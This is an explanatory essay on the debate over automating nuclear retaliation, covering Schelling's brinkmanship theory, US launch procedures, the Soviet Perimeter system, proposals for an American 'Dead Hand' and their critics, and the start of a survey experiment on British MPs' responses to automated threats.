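# Evangelists, Cassandras and Warriors: Three Camps on AI in Nuclear Strategy

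## Who the three camps are and how nuclear launch decisions are made

Countries with nuclear weapons rely on computers throughout the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to the missiles, and strategists disagree about how much of that work artificial intelligence (AI) should take over. One much-disputed idea is automated retaliation, in which machines would carry out or trigger part of the nuclear response so that an enemy could not escape punishment by killing the leaders who would order it. In *The New Fire*, a book on AI and geopolitics, Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie (2022) sort the people who argue about AI into evangelists, Cassandras and warriors. In a passage that Engadget published as *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, they write that automated retaliation has "strategic appeal to some warriors but raises grave concern for Cassandras".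 Evangelists also object, and want AI kept out of brinkmanship, the practice of putting pressure on an opponent by raising the risk of a war that would ruin both sides.

The three camps are positions in the wider debate about AI, of which nuclear weapons are a small part. *The New Fire*, a 2022 post on the blog Reimagining the Future, summarizes the book it is named after. It describes evangelists as people who think humanity should tend the new technology for everyone's benefit. Cassandras, named after the Trojan priestess whose true prophecies nobody heeded, expect AI to be less useful and more dangerous than its promoters do. Warriors want AI for national security as well as for science, and think it can help to deter or win wars. In *BOOK REVIEW*, the cyber analyst James Voorhees describes the first two camps as more extreme, with evangelists who see no downside to well-managed AI and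 Cassandras who predict disaster. He also reports the book's finding that many evangelists have an anti-military bias, which Google encountered when it began work on Project Maven, an AI project for the Pentagon.

In Buchanan and Imbrie's scheme, evangelists are among those who want AI kept out of nuclear command. The name may suggest the opposite, because in business a technology evangelist promotes a product for every possible use. Buchanan and Imbrie would class an enthusiast for automated retaliation as a warrior.

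Buchanan and Imbrie chose the labels, which are not quite neutral. Cassandra's prophecies came true in the myth, so calling an opponent a Cassandra implies that the opponent will turn out to be right. In an interview with Bocconi University, Imbrie said that all three perspectives are legitimate and that they overlap in practice, so a person can put national security first and still support spending on testing and safety. It seems best to read the camps as positions that a person can hold on one question and drop on the next. A general might be a warrior about drones and a Cassandra about missile warning. The word "some" in the quoted sentence matters for the same reason, since Buchanan and Imbrie do not say that warriors as a group want automated retaliation.

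Buchanan and Imbrie, who wrote *The New Fire*, both have backgrounds in security. Buchanan directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at Georgetown University, and he was the White House's special adviser on AI when John Ringquist (2024) reviewed the book for a military journal. Imbrie teaches at Georgetown and has advised the State Department.

### What a nuclear threat has to achieve

Mutually assured destruction is the condition in which each of two countries could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists call the ability to hit back after such an attack a second-strike capability. Imbrie and Buchanan give several reasons neither superpower could take that ability away from the other during the Cold War. The victim would have noticed the launch and had at least a little time to react. The attacker would have needed enough warheads to fire several at every silo,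 submarine and bomber. Hardest of all, the attacker would have needed to locate submarines under the ocean, mobile launchers on the roads and bombers in the air.

Besides surviving weapons, retaliation needs a living person with the authority to order it and a working link between that person and the weapons. An attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off is called a decapitation strike. In theory, it could leave a country with hundreds of intact missiles and nobody able to fire them. Automated retaliation would close this gap, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system better known as the Dead Hand.

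Nuclear threats also have a credibility problem, which would remain even if the leaders were perfectly safe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) observes that carrying out a strategic threat usually hurts the side that made it. The threat is meant to prevent an act, and revenge afterwards gains nothing, so an enemy may not believe it. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, the psychologist David Barash (2020) compares this to a police officer who tells a bank robber to stop or the officer will blow up the robber, the officer and the whole city, a threat the robber has good reason to ignore.

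Schelling distinguishes two kinds of coercive threat. A threat that deters is meant to keep an opponent from starting something, while a threat that compels is meant to make the opponent do something or stop something already under way. His example is a pair of cars. If I park across your road, I can sit still while you decide whether to hit me. If you are parked across my road and I want you gone, I have to arrange to hit you unless you move, which is harder to do and harder to believe. Threats that compel therefore often work by starting the punishment and continuing until the opponent gives in. That is impossible with nuclear war, because nobody can inflict a little of it and then wait for a reply.

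Schelling's way out is to create a little *risk* of war, which he calls the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener brings about a situation in which war may break out whether or not anyone chooses it. If the threatener could still choose whether to attack, the opponent might guess that the choice would be no. Schelling pictures two people roped together near a drop. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the rope would drag both down. But the brink is a curved slope with uncertain footing, and one climber can walk further down it, so that both might fall despite their best efforts. In Barash's retelling, the climber leaps and shuffles wildly at the edge of a crevasse, where a gust of wind could make them fall even though they would be too prudent to jump.

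A limited risk of war can succeed where a threat of certain war fails. Suppose each side would lose 100 units of value in a war, while the disputed prize is worth 10 to the threatener and 4 to the opponent. Nobody will believe a threat of certain war, because the threatener would lose 100 over something worth 10. A 5 per cent risk of war means an average loss of 5 for each side. The threatener will accept that for a prize worth 10, and the opponent does better to give in and lose only 4. Any risk between 4 and 10 per cent works with these numbers. If the opponent values the prize more than the threatener does, no level of risk works, which is why theorists describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

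But the risk accumulates. If each period carries an independent chance *p* of war, the chance that war has broken out after *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Schelling mentions a risk of 1 per cent for each week the enemy refuses to comply. That comes to nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. The enemy needs time to give in, so the weekly risk has to be small.

Schelling also imagined an automatic version, a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if it lands on the wrong number. Its owner tells the Russians the odds, shows them that nobody can stop the box, and promises that it will run until they meet the demand. In a footnote, Schelling adds that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, because an enemy then has less reason to test the owner's nerve. This is probably the best short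 argument for machines in brinkmanship, but it depends on the enemy knowing about the box and believing in it.

Automated retaliation differs from the roulette box, which creates risk on purpose until the opponent complies. A retaliation system is supposed to fire only after an attack, so with perfect sensors it would add no risk of accidental war. With imperfect sensors, it adds a risk of firing on a false alarm, which an opponent cannot end by conceding. The operators could limit this risk by switching the system on only in a crisis, but the danger would then be greatest when, Schelling thought, human and mechanical errors are probably already more likely.

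Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, think Schelling's theory leaves out the people. Accidents happen in a crisis, but leaders still choose how to respond to them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, but neither event started a war by itself. Pauly and McDermott attribute the element of chance in brinkmanship largely to human emotion. A leader carried away by anger or humiliation might do something that a calm one never would, and the other side knows it. If this is right, a threat can be frightening while a person keeps full control over the weapons, so brinkmanship does not need a machine. They make an exception for a doomsday machine that already exists, because it removes the conscious choice to retaliate. Their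 argument therefore counts against automating retaliation to make threats credible, but it does not address the worry about decapitation, because it depends on the leaders being alive.

### From the first sensor to the launch

The systems that connect leaders to nuclear weapons are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American version has the fullest public description. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to the service's *Defense Primer* (2025), these systems must work at all times, including during and after an attack. They must also meet the competing demands of letting the president order a strike in a crisis and preventing an unauthorised one.

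An American launch decision would go roughly as follows.

1. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch.
2. Computers fuse the separate streams of data into one picture. This step has used automation since the 1950s, when the United States began building SAGE, a network that combined radar data on possible Soviet bombers. Each of its twenty sites had two computers weighing 250 tons apiece.
3. Officers assess whether the warning is real. They can make two kinds of error: a false positive is an alarm without an attack, and a false negative is an attack without an alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged, correctly, that he was looking at a false positive.
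4. If the warning seems serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military advisers, in the description of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).
5. The advisers set out response options and the president picks one, or none. The president alone has the authority to order nuclear use.
6. Senior officers authenticate the order, which means they confirm that it came from the president.
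7. The order travels down a human chain of command to the crews.
8. The crews launch.

The president's advisers have less power than this list might suggest, because once the president gives an order, they must pass it on and carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* recounts that General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". If a president ordered a launch, Milley would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure that the president understood its implications. In the American case, then, "a human decides" means that the president alone decides, with whatever information steps one to four have provided.

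The decision also has to be made quickly. Imbrie and Buchanan write that a missile would have needed 23 minutes to reach Moscow after the alarm in Petrov's bunker. As a rule of thumb, a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the American and Russian heartlands, and perhaps ten to fifteen minutes from a submarine close to the coast. Suppose, for illustration, that detection and assessment take five minutes and that everything after the president's choice takes another five. A 23-minute flight then leaves 13 minutes for the conference and the decision, and a 12-minute flight leaves two. Hypersonic glide vehicles could shrink the margin further, because they manoeuvre and approach at low altitude, where ground-based sensors have trouble detecting them.

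The time pressure on launch decisions varies by country and situation. It is worst under a policy of launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads explode, so as not to lose the missiles on the ground. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the danger of such a launch depends on what forces a country owns. Missiles in silos are easy to find, so their owner may feel obliged to launch them before they are destroyed, while submarines at sea can wait. Lin does not argue for scrapping the silos, but his example shows that some of the pressure for faster machines comes from choices about which weapons to keep and where to put them, rather than from modern war itself. The threat of decapitation is harder to remove, because a submarine's ability to wait does not protect a president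 targeted by an incoming warhead.

### Which kind of machine, and where the human stands

"Automation" covers at least three sorts of software. The oldest follows fixed rules written by a programmer. For example, a rule might sound the alarm if two satellites and one radar all report a launch within a minute. Even if the rule is bad, an engineer can in principle trace why the alarm went off and argue about whether it should have. Perimeter worked with if-then commands of this type, so Engadget's headline uses "AI" more loosely than is usual today.

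In machine learning, a program learns from examples instead of following written rules. During training, engineers give it a large amount of data, such as sensor readings labeled "missile" or "not a missile", and it adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the labels. It then applies those parameters to new readings, a phase called inference. Lin stresses that this is still a way of programming a computer, so it could be used almost anywhere in the nuclear system that already has a computer. He also stresses that a person who inspects the vast set of parameters generally cannot turn them back into rules, which makes it difficult to find out why the program classified one flash as a missile and another as a reflection.

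Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that are trained mostly on text and reply in text. They would be a poor choice for reading raw radar signals. They could more plausibly summarise reports or draft options for a commander during the discussions in steps four and five. Lin notes that these models absorb the biases and limits of the text they learn from.

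These differences affect what counts as evidence. A story about a Soviet if-then system is evidence about fixed rules and the people who trusted them. It may well apply to a neural network too, but anyone who says so has to explain how, because a network can fail where a fixed rule would have worked and can also handle cases that no programmer foresaw.

The human's role in a system is separate from the type of software it uses, and is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve the action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene. A supervisor on the loop needs time to notice a mistake and stop it, so when a missile takes only minutes to arrive, a person who is on the loop by design can be out of it in practice.

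Lin writes that no serious proposal has emerged for letting a computer make the actual decision to launch, while Imbrie and Buchanan report American proposals for a new system like the Dead Hand, also called Perimeter. Both can be true if an automated retaliation system leaves the last step, step eight, to a human, as Perimeter left the launch to an officer in a bunker. The earlier steps might then involve no human.

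Lin illustrates the main weakness of the phrase "human in the loop" with a hypothetical command chain that has no people in it, starting with satellite and radar data and ending with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, so a human is in the loop. But the leader has only the information the machine supplied, and people tend to defer too much to computer output, which psychologists call automation bias. Lin finds it unclear whether official promises to keep a human "in the loop" cover the assessment of early warnings or recommendations about targets. If they do not, a government could keep its promise and still leave its leader with 13 minutes, one recommendation and no independent way to check it.

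## Why automated retaliation appeals to warriors

A leader with 13 minutes and one recommendation may launch on a false alarm or wait too long to answer a real attack. Some warriors would avoid that choice by deciding in advance and leaving machines to act if the leaders die or run out of time. Most of the evidence on this idea comes from the Soviet officers and engineers who worked on Perimeter, and from two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build a counterpart. Perimeter was designed to act after nuclear weapons had exploded, while the American system would act on a warning of incoming missiles. Several of the most serious objections to the American system arise from that difference.

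### How Perimeter worked

The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, explained the origins of the system in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). In the late 1970s NATO was preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin feared that they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target. Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know.

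Soviet procedures were too slow for such short flights, and a Pershing would have landed while the leaders were still deciding. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the procedures in a 1992 interview printed in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Satellites could detect American missiles at launch, about 30 minutes before impact. Soviet commanders did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar picked up the warheads, about 14 minutes before the first would land. The leaders could then take ten minutes to decide, and the order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

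Korobushin may also have made the warning system sound better than it was. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a website about Russia's arsenal, the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not rely on two types of sensor to confirm an attack. It therefore could not build its command system around early warning in the American way.

Perimeter let the leaders wait. Hoffman, Imbrie and Buchanan, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describe roughly this sequence.

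1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on. In peacetime it stays off.
2. Sensors look for signs that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory, such as seismic shocks and bursts of radiation.
3. If the sensors find such signs, the system tests its links to the General Staff, the headquarters of the Soviet armed forces. While the links work, it launches nothing. If some time then passes without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, because somebody is presumably alive to order a response.
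4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes directly to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers in the bunker go ahead, small command rockets fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

The accounts differ about who checks the conditions. In Hoffman's version, three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground check for themselves whether the switch is on, whether the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are cut, and whether there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. In Imbrie and Buchanan's version, the if-then program checks the conditions and a single junior officer receives the result. An officer who receives his authority from a program has less reason to check the lines himself, so he might not discover that a technical fault had cut them.

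The best argument for the design is that it could have prevented a launch on a false alarm. Nicholas Thompson (2009) interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, for the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. In a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, say Perimeter was meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis, by guaranteeing that Moscow could still hit back later, and was not intended as a traditional doomsday machine. If an alarm like the one Petrov saw in 1983 had reached the Kremlin during a crisis, the leaders could have turned on Perimeter and waited, instead of having to choose within minutes between firing and perhaps losing the chance to fire. Because no warheads would have exploded, the system would not have launched.

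This benefit depends on the sensors and the communication links not failing together. John Hines, who conducted the 1992 interview, asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, and Korobushin answered that it was switched on only in a crisis. But in a crisis, cyberattacks or conventional bombing might also have cut the lines to Moscow, leaving the officers in the bunker as the last safeguard.

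### Whether the Soviets removed the officers

Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic version, but the witnesses disagree about whether anyone built it. Part of the confusion comes from the names. According to Rijmenants (2010), who summarises the testimony of the Communist Party defence official Vitalii Kataev, the Dead Hand was a sensor trigger for command missiles that people could also fire with an ordinary order. Hoffman uses "Dead Hand" only for the plan without people, and says that the Soviets dropped it because even they thought it too risky to entrust the decision to computers.

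The engineer Viktor Surikov gave the same account in a 1993 interview in the collection by Hines and colleagues. He said that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The director of his institute and the party secretary responsible for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

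But Korobushin had told Hines nine months earlier that the automatic system existed. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would launch the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), editors at the National Security Archive, an American research group, compare the testimony in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored such systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the automatic trigger was in place and that the leaders would switch it on only in a crisis.

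Surikov's account seems more credible. He had designed the trigger and might have been expected to boast that it worked, whereas Korobushin had a reason to make the system sound formidable, since he brought it up to show an American that PD-59 "would have been futile". The evidence for both accounts is thin because the printed interviews are summaries from notes. Korobushin may also have been describing the version with officers without mentioning them.

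Less is known about Perimeter's present state. Bruce Blair, a former American launch-control officer, made the system public in the New York Times soon after the Cold War, and The Independent reported that other specialists found his account unlikely but possible. Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that Perimeter was still in place but on lower alert. Warrior Maven reports that General Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, later told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was working and had been improved. When President Vladimir Putin announced a command post hardened against nuclear attack, The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned reports of a system that would launch missiles automatically, but did not establish that it exists in that form. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), James Johnson, a strategic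 studies scholar at Aberdeen, notes media claims that Perimeter now uses AI, but none of these sources gives technical details to support them. Russia probably still has some version of Perimeter, but nobody outside Russia has shown publicly how much it leaves to people.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

Perimeter's designers were mainly worried about decapitation. Other arguments for automation concern credibility, and for these Imbrie and Buchanan cite the nuclear theorist Herman Kahn, who used the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Kahn's skilful player gets into the car visibly drunk, wearing very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is moving fast. His opponent sees that he cannot swerve and so has to swerve himself. Kahn's driver wins by removing his own ability to back down, whereas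 Schelling's roulette box leaves the outcome to chance. Automated retaliation would likewise make a leader's threat credible by removing his ability to back down, even if the enemy expects him to lose his nerve.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. One country, the threatener, has installed a machine that may launch if another country, the target, defies it. The target gains 10 if it defies the threat and nothing happens, loses 10 if it yields, and loses 1,000 in a nuclear war. If it puts the chance of a launch at *p*, its average result from defiance is

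10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 10 − 1,010*p*.

This is worse than losing 10 once *p* is above 20/1,010, or about 2 per cent, so the target should yield even if it thinks the machine would probably fail to fire.

Suppose that the threat always makes the target yield, but there is a risk *q* that the machine will launch by mistake during the crisis. If the threatener gains 10 when the target yields and loses 1,000 in a nuclear war, its average result is 10 − 1,010*q*, which is positive only while *q* is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If the risk is higher, the threatener would do better to leave the machine off and give up the gain.

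The accident risk also weakens the threat, because the target faces that risk whether or not it yields. Only the *extra* danger from defiance gives it a reason to yield. With a 1 per cent accident risk, the target yields only if it thinks defiance would raise the total chance of launch above about 3 per cent. Kahn also saw that both players in a game of chicken might throw away their steering wheels. If two countries each ran a machine with an accident risk of half a per cent, the chance that at least one would fire by mistake would be just under 1 per cent, which is enough to cancel the gain.

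By these numbers, the machine seems least useful where the existing threat already works. A country considering a nuclear attack on New York would surely put the chance of American retaliation far above 2 per cent, as long as a president was alive to order it. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would not change its decision. The machine matters more after a decapitation strike, when the chance of a human order might fall close to zero. It also matters when the threatened government is desperate. A government that would lose 500 by yielding, perhaps because it would fall from power, gives in only if it puts the chance of launch above about 50 per cent.

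Warriors could fairly object that a state threatening automated retaliation should compare the risk of an accidental launch with the risk of an attack, not with perfect safety. If a crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of a decapitation strike, and the machine cuts this to half a per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance of accidental launch, the total danger falls from 2 to about 1.5 per cent. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but nobody has measured either risk.

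The steering wheel trick also fails if the opponent can't see it. The Soviets kept Perimeter secret until after the Cold War, so it was close to useless for frightening Washington. Hoffman calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake and says that Yarynich agreed. Hoffman guesses that Moscow feared the Americans would target the system if they knew about it. The secrecy looks less foolish if Yarynich and Zheleznyakov are right that Perimeter was meant to assure Soviet leaders that they could wait before launching, since that did not depend on whether the Americans knew.

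Johnson adds a more psychological argument on the warriors' side. Leaders may find it easier to step back when the danger comes from a machine rather than a rival's will, because yielding then does less harm to their reputation. But he concludes that the risks rule out any likely gains, partly because an enemy or a third party could feed false data to an automatic system. He also argues that a machine lacks the proper authority that just war theory, the traditional ethics of warfare, requires of anyone who starts a war. Schelling's mathematics cannot show whether real opponents back down more readily from a machine, but a survey of British members of parliament has tested a similar question.

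### The case for an American Dead Hand

During the Cold War, the United States automated warning and communications but left the decision to launch to the president. The SAGE network sent warnings to the air defence command so that fighters could intercept incoming bombers. Imbrie and Buchanan put its cost at almost 100 billion dollars in 2022 money, more than twice as much as the Manhattan Project. The American system for emergency messages could automatically send a launch order to commanders in the field, but only after a person had activated it.

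In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), published by the defence website War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin call SAGE an early effort to use primitive AI in nuclear command. They argue that the old division of labour now leaves the president too little time. Soviet bombers took hours to arrive, but a RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile may leave six minutes between launch and impact. They also worry that an enemy might use stealthy cruise missiles to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. The president might then have to decide with damaged communications and conflicting reports.

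They consider three remedies that do not involve AI. The first is to build forces that can survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. This could deter an enemy, but it means accepting many American deaths, and possibly the president's, before responding. The second is to attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is preparing to strike, which they describe as against American values but possibly better than destruction. The third is to put American missiles close to Russia and China, so that both countries have equally short warnings and agree to negotiate, but this fails if any nuclear power refuses.

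Their fourth option is an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI would detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list, and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin point out that this would be more than a dead man's switch, because the system would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". It would have to determine from sensor data alone whether an attack was happening, how large it was and which plan it matched. Perimeter had only one response and waited for explosions. The AI system would be faster, but it would lose the safeguard of waiting for explosions, which made Perimeter relatively safe.

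They acknowledge that a program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practice nuclear war in the same way, so they consider a narrow system more realistic than one that learns generally. Their main complaint is that nobody in the American debate has dealt with shrinking decision time. They say this concerns them more than whether America builds their system or takes another path.

Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks, 2024) makes the case more insistently, citing China's rapid nuclear expansion, Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. It also describes the system in more detail. After an election, the new president would meet with advisers in peacetime, consider a range of possible attacks and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system, which would have two modes.

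In manual mode, the software would speed up the processing of warning data. Once an emergency conference began, it would show the president the option closest to the one chosen in peacetime, as a check on decisions made under stress. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the nearest scenario and would itself authorise the response. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy, like the driver in Kahn's game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window.

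Manual mode is worth considering even for people who reject the rest of the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the president does not take part in the regular command exercises and may have less than ten minutes to understand the situation and choose a response. A president who had thought through the options beforehand would probably decide better than one who first saw them during an attack. But the president could get this benefit by rehearsing without AI.

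In automatic mode, a programmer's rule has to decide which of the president's plans is closest to the actual attack. Suppose the president has planned for a single warhead aimed at a military base and for an attack by hundreds of warheads, but three approach and one is heading for a city. The president can know the rule in advance, but cannot foresee every attack it will be applied to, or whether a foreign government will be calling to explain that the launch was a mistake.

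### What the critics replied

Several critics disputed the premise that time is running out. In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien goes through the new Russian weapons one by one. Avangard, the hypersonic glide vehicle, is hard to track but slower than a traditional missile over a long flight, so it may leave the president more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could destroy a port but could not reach the American nuclear headquarters in Nebraska. He concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real threat, but they have been one for decades. He thinks Russia wants the new weapons to get past American missile defences, as Putin has openly said.

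This is a strong reply to the 2019 article, and Lowther and McGiffin do not address it in their sequel. They still mention new types of weapon, but they now put more weight on the combined size of the Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals. Having more weapons does not make them arrive sooner, although it may allow an enemy to attack more targets at once, including the command system.

O'Brien also doubts that the machine would have reliable information. An enemy has every reason to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to attack the sensors and communications once it starts. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every stone. A nuclear command system might have to tell an enemy attack from a broken data link, and he asks how a system designed to ignore missing data could still solve the problem of speed. He would use AI to help analysts instead. In 1962 American intelligence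 had photographs of a Soviet ship at a nuclear storage site and later in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected them earlier would have been valuable even with no power to launch weapons.

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so an early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulations, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019). Lowther and McGiffin partly answer this in the War on the Rocks sequel, where they say the existing warning system collects plenty of data from which algorithms could learn narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. Tests and space launches do produce such heat, but automatic mode depends on judging whether a country has started a war, which is harder than recognising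 a launch.

Warriors propose to guard against error with redundancy. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before data moved forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. They compare this to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The protection depends on the algorithms making different mistakes, but those that learn from the same simulations may make the same ones. Having a person settle disagreements also brings back the time pressure that the machine was supposed to remove, and lets an enemy who can confuse one algorithm stall the automatic response. Yet the safeguard is lost if nobody has to settle them.

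Horowitz's main objection in 2019 was that the United States does not need the speed, because it can absorb some changes in warning time as long as it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin replied, in Field's account, that a second strike means there has already been a first one. The same is true of their own system, since automatic retaliation does not stop incoming warheads. It may save American missiles by launching them before they are hit, but it can protect people in the targeted cities only by deterring the attack. The question is therefore whether a faster response deters better than a certain but slower one.

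Critics also propose cheaper ways to deal with decapitation. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, back-up infrastructure and restoring mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft so that it can stay in the air longer. He also mentions sending submarines to sea with a "Letter of Last Resort", the sealed instructions a British prime minister leaves for the crew in case the government is destroyed. The letter does much of what Lowther and McGiffin want, because the leader decides in advance and the decision survives the leader. But people open the letter, and they have time to listen for signs that their country still exists. For a country with submarines, this seems a better answer to decapitation than an automatic mode in Washington.

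### Why doubt about retaliation makes automation tempting

Horowitz (2026) extends his reply to nuclear states in general in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A country sure it can hit back gains little from responding faster and risks a great deal from an error. It has more reason to accept an unreliable machine if it fears losing its weapons or its leaders. He adds that leaders generally dislike tying their own hands and militaries want weapons that work, so it would take considerable pressure for them to accept such risks.

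He admits that nobody has enough evidence to test this, because countries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. The Soviet case fits his argument fairly well, though. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Burr and Savranskaya report that the Soviets felt insecure even when they had more land-based missiles than the United States. The Soviets went further towards automation than the Americans, but by most accounts their low confidence did not lead them to full automation, and they left the launch decision to officers in a bunker.

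Horowitz's argument also helps explain why the American writers disagree. Lowther and McGiffin favour automation because they doubt that the United States can still detect an attack and direct a response in time. O'Brien rejects it because he trusts the submarines to survive. Someone who accepts Horowitz's reasoning should probably prefer the first of Lowther and McGiffin's alternatives, forces that can survive an attack, because such forces remove the reason for automating retaliation.

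He sees interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers in present-day Russia, and links it to a sense of weakness in conventional forces. Russia's nuclear weapons should survive an attack, since many are on submarines or mobile launchers, but its leaders may be less confident about surviving in Moscow. The newspaper interviewer who asked Yesin about missiles that could arrive in two or three minutes assumed that Perimeter would then be Russia's only hope. Automated retaliation is therefore tempting mainly when leaders doubt that the chain of command would survive, even if they are confident that the weapons would.

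The United States appears the least likely of the three countries to automate launch. Horowitz thinks its trust in its second strike may be one reason senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system, and Washington has promised to keep a human in the loop. That could change if its submarines became easier to find. AI might help an enemy combine data from undersea sensors and drones, but Horowitz expects tracking to remain difficult because small underwater vehicles have limited power and communicate poorly. On land, an enemy that locates a mobile launcher still has to hit it before it moves. If tracking submarines and hitting mobile launchers both became easier, AI used for surveillance could make leaders more willing to use AI for retaliation, even in a country that had never wanted a Dead Hand.

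Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be more tempted, but he does not place China on this scale, and the evidence on China is mixed. Imbrie and Buchanan report that, according to some analysts, Chinese planners worry most about detecting an attack too late, while American planners worry more about false alarms. That would make AI warning attractive to China, though its larger arsenal should reduce the worry because more missiles would survive a first strike. But Horowitz also expects authoritarian governments to be more willing to take risks with AI, since they distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer people between the leader's order and the launch. A government with that motive might automate the steps in which soldiers carry out the order, even if it was confident that its missiles would survive.

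## An experiment on whether automated threats make opponents back down

Kahn's trick works only if the other driver swerves. History offers little evidence on whether politicians would, because there is almost no record of a government using an automated launch system to win a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, therefore asked British members of parliament (MPs) and members of the public how they would respond to such a system. Joshua Schwartz studies emerging technology at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz is the political scientist who argued against an American Dead Hand in 2019. They preregistered the experiments, filing their predictions before collecting any answers so that they could not rewrite them to fit the results.

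### One invasion and three threats

All respondents read a story set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has formally ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, and Britain leads the NATO force based there. Putin then threatens NATO in one of three ways.

- The ambiguous threat is a warning not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. Putin says that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack, but he does not mention nuclear weapons.
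- In the explicit threat under human control, Putin says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. He would make the final decision himself.
- In the explicit automated threat, he says the same but adds that Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon if its early-warning sensors detect the attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

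Everyone read the ambiguous version first. Each member of the public then read one of the two explicit versions, assigned at random. The two groups should be alike on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the difference in the threat. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so every MP read both explicit versions, in random order.

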